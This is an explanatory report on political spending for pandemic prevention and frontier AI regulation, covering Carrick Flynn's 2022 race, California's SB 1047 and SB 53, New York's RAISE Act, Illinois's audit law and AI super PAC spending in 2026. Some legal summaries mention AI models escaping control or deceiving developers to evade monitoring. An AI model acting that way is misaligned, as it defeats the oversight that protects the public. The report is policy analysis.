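The same supporter later accepted this point and guessed that Flynn would have had a 5% chance without the money. The 80% estimate was also optimistic, since two of the three forecasters listed by Ballotpedia rated the district a toss-up.

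| Assumptions | Calculation | Cost per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $13m ÷ (0.30 × 0.80) | $54 million |
| 5% chance without the money | $13m ÷ (0.25 × 0.80) | $65 million |
| Also, even odds in November | $13m ÷ (0.25 × 0.50) | $104 million |
| Also, only a 10% chance with the money | $13m ÷ (0.05 × 0.50) | $520 million |

Another supporter suggested the 10% after seeing the result. One defeat can't show that 30% was wrong, but a two-to-one loss makes it less believable. Before the vote, a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about even odds, which some supporters took to mean that the race was close. Even odds could equally have meant that nobody knew who was ahead, in which case a few extra votes were unlikely to decide the race.

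These figures are also averages. Suppose the first $3 million raised Flynn's chance of winning the primary by 20 points, by making him known, and the next $10 million raised it by five. If he then had an 80% chance of winning in November, the cost per expected seat would have been about $19 million for the first $3 million spent and $250 million for the rest. The formula can therefore justify some of the spending without justifying all of it.

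The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. Snyder-Beattie had assumed that electing Flynn would add at least a 1 in 500 chance of Congress eventually passing something like the $65 billion plan, worth $130 million in expected spending. He was right to ask what Flynn would add, because another Democrat would probably hold the seat if Flynn lost. If the plan had a 1 in 500 chance of passing with Flynn in office and a 1 in 1,000 chance with Salinas after some lobbying, electing Flynn would add only $65 million in expected spending. The gain would be smaller still if his rival were better on other issues.

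Supporters also argued that the spending would lead other candidates to adopt the cause in the hope of similar help. It might have, but Flynn's two-to-one defeat gave those candidates little reason to think such help would win them an election.

### Why the money didn't work

Candidates with more money usually do better in open primaries. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* applied a model by the political scientist Adam Bonica to the race and found that a candidate with Flynn's share of the money, about 90%, should have had roughly an 85% chance of winning. But money and success are correlated partly because donors back candidates who are already popular. About 80% of the itemised donations to Salinas came from Oregon, compared with 2.5% of Flynn's, so his fundraising was weak evidence of local support. The post concludes that early "seed" money helps a candidate but a flood of money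 may not.

Flynn's supporters mostly blamed his loss on things a future candidate could fix. He had never held office, had few recent ties to the district and had voted in only two elections since turning 18. One supporter noted that Flynn still came second of nine, and thought he would probably have won if he had held local office first. (Alex Bores, whose 2026 congressional primary in New York drew AI money on both sides, was already a state legislator.) The same supporter thought the race had taught valuable lessons, but a critic replied that ten minutes of reading about how to run for Congress would have taught most of them.

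A local Democratic organiser who helped run a forum where Flynn spoke thought the campaign had more basic problems. She wrote that he "remained an enigma" to voters even though they sometimes saw three of his advertisements in an hour. He said on his website that he had directed a billion dollars to children's health programmes, and people asked her how he had done it and with whom. He promised to defend abortion rights without explaining how, while Salinas could point to years of work on health care and the environment. The organiser found fewer than ten donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 to Salinas. She thought his supporters would have achieved more by using their money to interest Salinas in pandemics.

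Her account explains more of the result, because the ads gave voters little idea of why Flynn was running. VanderHart reported that the ads presented him as a friend to seniors and a job creator, and that his website listed pandemics below several other issues. Even if he had won, he could not have claimed that voters had endorsed the $65 billion plan.

Because of the source of the money, rivals and local reporters called Flynn the cryptocurrency candidate, although he showed little interest in the subject. Their suspicion was understandable, because Sam Bankman-Fried had given $2 million to an industry PAC and was testifying to Congress about how to regulate his own business. Gabe Bankman-Fried insisted that stopping the next pandemic was his only goal.

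The PAC also supported Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Morgan McGarvey in Kentucky, who won their primaries on the day Flynn lost. It spent much less on each of them than on Flynn. As with the winning candidates the Council for a Livable World supported, nobody knows whether they would have won without the money.

In Vermont, the network's choice had little to do with policy. Puck's *Inside S.B.F.’s Woke Shit Influence Scheme* reports that Sam Bankman-Fried's aides had liked Molly Gray's commitment to pandemic preparedness but turned against her after a bad video call. A super PAC that had appeared to have no money then spent more than $1 million helping her opponent, Becca Balint, who won.

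### California and the collapse of FTX

The brothers also sought pandemic funding outside Congress. They put $12 million into a California ballot measure that would have taxed personal income above $5 million an additional 0.75% for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* (2023) reports that analysts expected it to raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year. Half would have gone to a new state institute for detecting and preventing pandemics. The rest would have gone to public health agencies and school improvements such as air filters, according to *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried's Political Ambitions* (2024).

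The campaign for California's public health tax had enough signatures for the November 2022 ballot but deliberately submitted them a day late, which moved the vote to 2024. KFF Health News' *California's Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year* reports that inflation had made voters anxious about the economy. Waiting for a better year was sensible, but it left the measure dependent on its donors for two more years.

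FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterm elections. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, after hearing that he had used customers' deposits for political donations, among other things. Prosecutors had also charged him with making tens of millions of dollars in illegal campaign contributions to both parties, but they dropped that charge, as Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* notes.

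The California committee had collected more than $21 million from groups funded by Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. By the end of March 2024 it had $28.56 left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deals would pull pandemic preparedness, children's health measures from November ballot* (2024). A critic of the measure had asked why a convicted criminal should get to write the state's laws. In June the measure's backers withdrew it in return for Governor Gavin Newsom's promise to widen an existing medical research programme, with no new money, to cover technologies that could help prevent pandemics.

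In 2022 Bankman-Fried talked of spending $100 million or more on the 2024 elections. No donor on that scale replaced him in the campaign for pandemic prevention. The cryptocurrency industry recovered much faster, and by 2024 its companies had put more than $100 million into a new group of super PACs. The companies still had a commercial reason to spend, and their campaign could survive the disgrace of any one donor.

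### The PREVENT Pandemics Act

Congress did pass a pandemic law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, six weeks after FTX collapsed. Patty Murray, the Democrat who chaired the Senate health committee, and Richard Burr, its senior Republican, had been negotiating it since 2021. Their committee approved it 20 to 2 in March 2022, and that December party leaders added it to a $1.7 trillion spending bill needed to keep the government open.

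The Act created a White House office to coordinate preparation for pandemics and required Senate confirmation for future directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Senate HELP Committee's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* also lists an annual report to Congress on preparedness. The Act barred federal funding for some research on dangerous pathogens in countries such as China. It did not provide the $30 billion, and negotiators dropped a proposed independent inquiry into the response to Covid-19.

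ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* lists the Act among the bills the group lobbied on, so the group may deserve a little of the credit. But Murray and Burr already held the positions that mattered, and Burr was about to retire. If Flynn had won, he would not have taken his seat until a week after the Act became law. Salinas won the seat that November by less than three points and kept it in 2024, according to OPB's *Democrat Andrea Salinas wins reelection in Oregon’s 6th Congressional District* (2024).

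The new institutions have given limited protection. Donald Trump could not abolish the White House office without Congress, but by the summer of 2025 his administration had left it almost empty. The Senate confirmed a CDC director under the new rule that July, and the administration dismissed her within a month. In August the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA was the technology behind the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the money would go to safer and broader types of vaccine, while many vaccine researchers said the decision would slow the response to a new virus. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, five years after Biden reversed Trump's first attempt to withdraw.

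## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

State legislators who worried about AI wanted to put duties on private companies, which could fight back, whereas the PREVENT Pandemics Act had mostly given new duties to government agencies. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. The three laws cover frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they don't forbid releasing a dangerous model.

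### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who ran for Congress in 2026, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an early version, under which developers needed a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one. Wiener later accepted "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases.

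The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers can estimate it before training starts. They can learn what the model can do only by testing it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million threshold.

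The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

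Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have had 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train such a model.

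If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and then $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

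### Supporters, opponents and pollsters

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on extreme risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among its supporters. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports Wiener's best argument, that the bill wrote into law what large AI companies had already promised to do. A company that kept its promises would have had little extra work, and its competitors could no longer have gained an advantage by skipping the same measures.

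OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in the industry at risk. Opponents also argued that companies might stop publishing their models' weights, which many researchers and small companies depend on. The bill made developers responsible for taking care over modified copies as well as the original, unless someone had spent heavily on retraining the copies, and a company can't foresee everything that strangers will do with a published model. Supporters replied that the bill demanded only reasonable care, and that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled.

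Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, criticised early drafts of the bill. After Wiener amended it in August, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Pollsters got opposite results by describing the bill differently. In late August 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found 70% in favour and 13% against. In its own poll, the Chamber described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and a risk that companies and jobs would leave the state. It found 28% in favour and 46% against.

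The Chamber's question was more misleading than the institute's, because the bill would have applied to a start-up only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million retraining one the bill already covered. But the institute's question didn't mention any costs. So the polls show that most people like the idea of safety tests, which is weaker than the claim in the title of Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Neither question measured how much voters cared about the issue, and Newsom had little reason to expect them to punish a veto.

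### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and rejected the view that a state had no business regulating such risks. His main objection was that the bill chose models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

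Newsom was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. But this was probably not his decisive objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The vetoed bill's focus on large models also left the state free to regulate small ones separately. In his veto message, Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against restricting the innovation they produced. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

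Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Wiener had enough votes in the Senate but was six short of the 54 he needed in the Assembly, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

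The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June 2025. It advised the state to base policy on empirical research and to make AI systems more transparent (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). It also called for rules to protect whistleblowers (CalMatters, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The report recommended a system for reporting incidents and more outside evaluation, but took no position on any particular bill.

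Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, and he rewrote it to follow the report. The bill's official findings cite the working group by name. One draft still required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final version dropped the audit requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, as did the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

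| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
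| Safety plan | Publish and follow one that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow one, with standards the developer chooses |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger |
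| Whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on a few points. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, since a model could escape control, or help someone steal it, before the public sees it. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Companies must explain whether and how they manage the risk, but the law sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

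The definition of an incident also changed. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer must report one kind of event before anybody is hurt: a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer first judges whether an event meets that description.

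### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill closer to SB 1047. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in 2026. Their case for the bill, published by the New York State Senate, cited OpenAI's finding that its models were close to being able to help novices recreate a known biological threat.

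The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also partly addressed Newsom's worry about smaller models. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, and get much of the larger model's ability for far less money. The bill covered models made this way if the computing used to make them cost more than $5 million.

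Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it the next year, a common arrangement in New York. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of a ban that depended on the word "unreasonable", though legislators could have addressed it by defining the term. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

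The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole text and replaced it with one based on California's law. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

| | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended in March 2026 | Illinois, signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for large developers | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
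| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including some thefts of weights | 72 hours, using California's narrower definition | 72 hours, using California's narrower definition |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | None | None | Yes |
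| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main duties begin | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Hochul kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days, but companies will have fewer events to report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law. Neither the original bill nor California's law included such an office, and it may eventually matter more than the size of the fines. The office can write further rules on reporting, and the companies will pay its costs. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without telling the office who owns the company.

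### The audit in Illinois

Illinois considered two very different bills in the spring of 2026. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability if a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion of damage, provided they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and met other conditions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed this bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Legislators instead sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker. It copied most of its duties from California and New York and added an annual audit. Both companies supported it. The House passed it unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and only a few senators voted against it.

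Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. The act bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

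TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. They probably will, since each company writes its own safety plan and some plans are vague. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers too little about auditing. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient to keep the work. The audit covers compliance with the law, so a company with a dangerous model could still pass.

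Illinois's frontier AI law stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This gave companies a reason to accept the law, as did the fact that it adds little work because it is modelled on the California and New York laws. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, so few large developers could ignore them. OpenAI welcomed the three laws as the beginning of a national framework, although Congress could still override them.

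### What legislators gave up

The final votes suggest that the concessions in California did more to win over the governor than the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 29 to 8 for SB 53, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. In New York, too, the legislature passed the stronger text and the governor weakened it. In both states, advocates had enough votes to pass a strict law but could not get the governor to accept it. Both governors were Democrats, as were the bills' main sponsors, so the disagreement was within one party.

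The laws that passed dropped the provisions that would have acted directly on a dangerous model: the ban on releasing it, the duty to be able to shut it down, and the general duty of reasonable care. A company could comply by publishing a plan that tolerates a high risk of catastrophe and following it exactly. It could also weaken its plan, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of the duties, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and one with $10 billion does so in less than an hour.

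Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, argued for it by citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility. The law covers weapons of mass destruction, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful supervision. It would not cover a shooting by a person whom a chatbot had encouraged. It would cover the utility attack only if a model had carried it out largely on its own or had evaded control, and if the attack threatened more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property.

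Defenders of the laws can answer that publishing safety plans changes companies' behaviour even without a strict standard. Once a company has put a promise in its plan, breaking it is illegal, and an employee who reports the breach has some legal protection. Victims of a disaster can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and the published plan would help them show what the company knew. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an analysis by a writer concerned with AI safety, calls the law "a pretty great step" and expresses hope that later laws will build on it. New York and Illinois give some support to this hope, since both started from California's text and added to it, New York with a new office and Illinois with an audit.

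None of this would stop a company that mistakenly believed its model was safe. SB 1047 might not have stopped it either, because a developer could have taken reasonable care and still missed the danger. But under the bill, outside auditors would have been checking the company's work since January 2026, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block a release that posed an unreasonable risk.

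The computing threshold is another weakness of the laws. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can match the best of its time without legally counting as a frontier model. California officials must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it. SB 1047 would have let an agency change it every year.

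### The first year of SB 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the only one of the three whose main duties applied that year. The clearest sign of compliance is that companies have published plans. OpenAI released a new one, designed to meet all three states' requirements, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. But large developers had published such plans voluntarily before the law, so it's hard to say how much difference the law made.

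An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce rules that companies write for themselves. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI denied this, saying the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that a company had misread its own plan.

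The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state's first summary, due from January 2027, will combine and anonymize the incident details. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

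## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Two legislators who wrote state laws on frontier AI ran for Congress in 2026. Scott Wiener of California won a House seat. Alex Bores of New York lost a Democratic primary in which AI super PACs spent more than $27 million, most of it to help him. The money came mainly from two networks whose donors had ties to the AI industry but disagreed about how far the government should regulate it. By November most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and dozens of towns voted to restrict data centres. Far fewer campaigns focused on the catastrophic risks that the state laws address.

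### Leading the Future

Technology investors and executives launched the political network Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

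Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. In its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), it promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best argument for a national standard. Companies sell the same model everywhere, so a law passed in California or New York can in effect regulate the whole country, although most Americans had no vote on it.

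The network copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* notes that one of the network's leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, and gave generously to friendly candidates in both parties. It sought to beat Brown in order to frighten other politicians. If such a threat works, it saves donors money because they have to carry it out only once or twice.

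### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Carson is a former Democratic congressman who had also argued for the 2022 law on catastrophic risk, and Stewart is a former Republican congressman. Their network centres on a 501(c)(4) non-profit, Public First Action. Of its three affiliated super PACs, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

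Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred it from spending the money on election advertisements, which journalists had assumed the gift would fund. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, revealed the restriction in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

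The restriction matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money for public education frees other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's gifts may also raise the amount that Public First Action can legally spend on elections. Lawyers usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work to mean less than half of its spending. On that reading, a group that spends $40 million on education could spend almost $40 million more on candidates. The boundary between education and election work is also blurred. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and told viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as election work.

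Only some of the election money can be traced to its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. But Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million in the spring from Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

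Anthropic argued that AI was improving faster than governments could prepare for it. One of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and the company thought the new state laws, which mainly require disclosure, were no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Public First's spokesman said a few billionaires should not decide the future of AI. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, a campaigner for tighter rules on political money said he would rather neither network existed, but as long as one did, he was glad some money supported regulation.

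Two other groups entered later and campaigned more openly against the industry. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, with support from technology workers, union members and AI safety researchers. Tomorrow Together backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores represented part of Manhattan in the state assembly and was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, he recalled learning in November 2025 that Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target. Its founders said they wanted to "make an example" of him. He proposed safety tests for frontier models and a tax on AI to compensate workers who lost their jobs to it.

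His main opponent was Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been policy director to Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. The table shows the main outside spending, as reported in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
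| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. The $27 million figure combines Leading the Future's $8 million with the roughly $19 million that all the AI safety groups spent. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted only the two big networks and got $21.3 million. Sataua's total of more than $40 million covers all outside money, including Bloomberg's. Sataua puts Public First's share at about $15 million, while Transformer puts it at $13 million, and no published account explains the difference. The $10 million in Bores's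 title is the amount Leading the Future had promised to spend.

Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, donated to the network.

On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, with most of the votes counted.

### Why Bores lost

If the attack ads moved two points from Bores to Lasher, they decided the race. That is possible, since Kalla and Broockman pooled experiments in primaries and found an average effect of 4.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. But voters saw more than twice as much advertising for Bores as against him, so the attack ads would have had to be far more effective per dollar than the ads supporting him.

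Many observers thought the attack had backfired. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when the network entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attack brought him national press coverage and helped his supporters raise money, possibly more than the attack cost. Some of his rise would have happened anyway, because little-known candidates become better known during a campaign and weaker ones drop back. Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%.

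The argument that the support was wasted rests on timing, since much of the $19 million arrived near the end. Polls in May already put the two men within four points of each other, some with Bores ahead, and Bores lost by four. The late money doesn't seem to have gained him much, though he might have fallen further behind without it as Bloomberg's money took effect.

The simplest explanation for the result is Lasher's local ties. He was the market's clear favourite before either AI network had spent anything, and he had the support of the outgoing congressman, the governor and a billionaire former mayor. The race was close enough that the attack could still have made the difference, but nobody can tell from one election. The result also offers some evidence about why Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon in 2022, a defeat that one of his supporters blamed on his never having held local office. Bores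 had held office and had passed a law on the subject his donors cared about, and he came much closer than Flynn but still lost.

Leading the Future gained little on policy from his defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a temporary national ban on building data centres. Addressing the two AI companies on election night, he said he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

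The network's larger aim was to influence politicians who were watching. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that such spending is partly a signal to them. Before the vote, Bores wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. If so, the advice didn't hold for long, because by the autumn many Democrats were campaigning against the industry. The attack also alarmed donors. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway said he would not donate again.

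### The results in November

Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites Transformer's tracker, which recorded $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. NDTV Profit reports much higher figures for the two main networks. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. These figures presumably include state races and issue advertising, which the trackers leave out. For comparison, the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk gave more than $445 million.

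By Transformer's count, the pro-regulation side outspent the industry in federal races, although in the spring Transformer had suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October and still had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races.

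Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won (85%), compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). These rates are a poor guide to which network spent its money better, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Suppose Leading the Future won 39 of 40 safe seats and two of eight close races, while Public First won all five of its safe seats and five of 12 close races. The totals would match the real ones, but Public First would have won 42% of its close races to Leading the Future's 25%. The actual split may be different. As with earlier funds, nobody knows how many of the winners needed the help.

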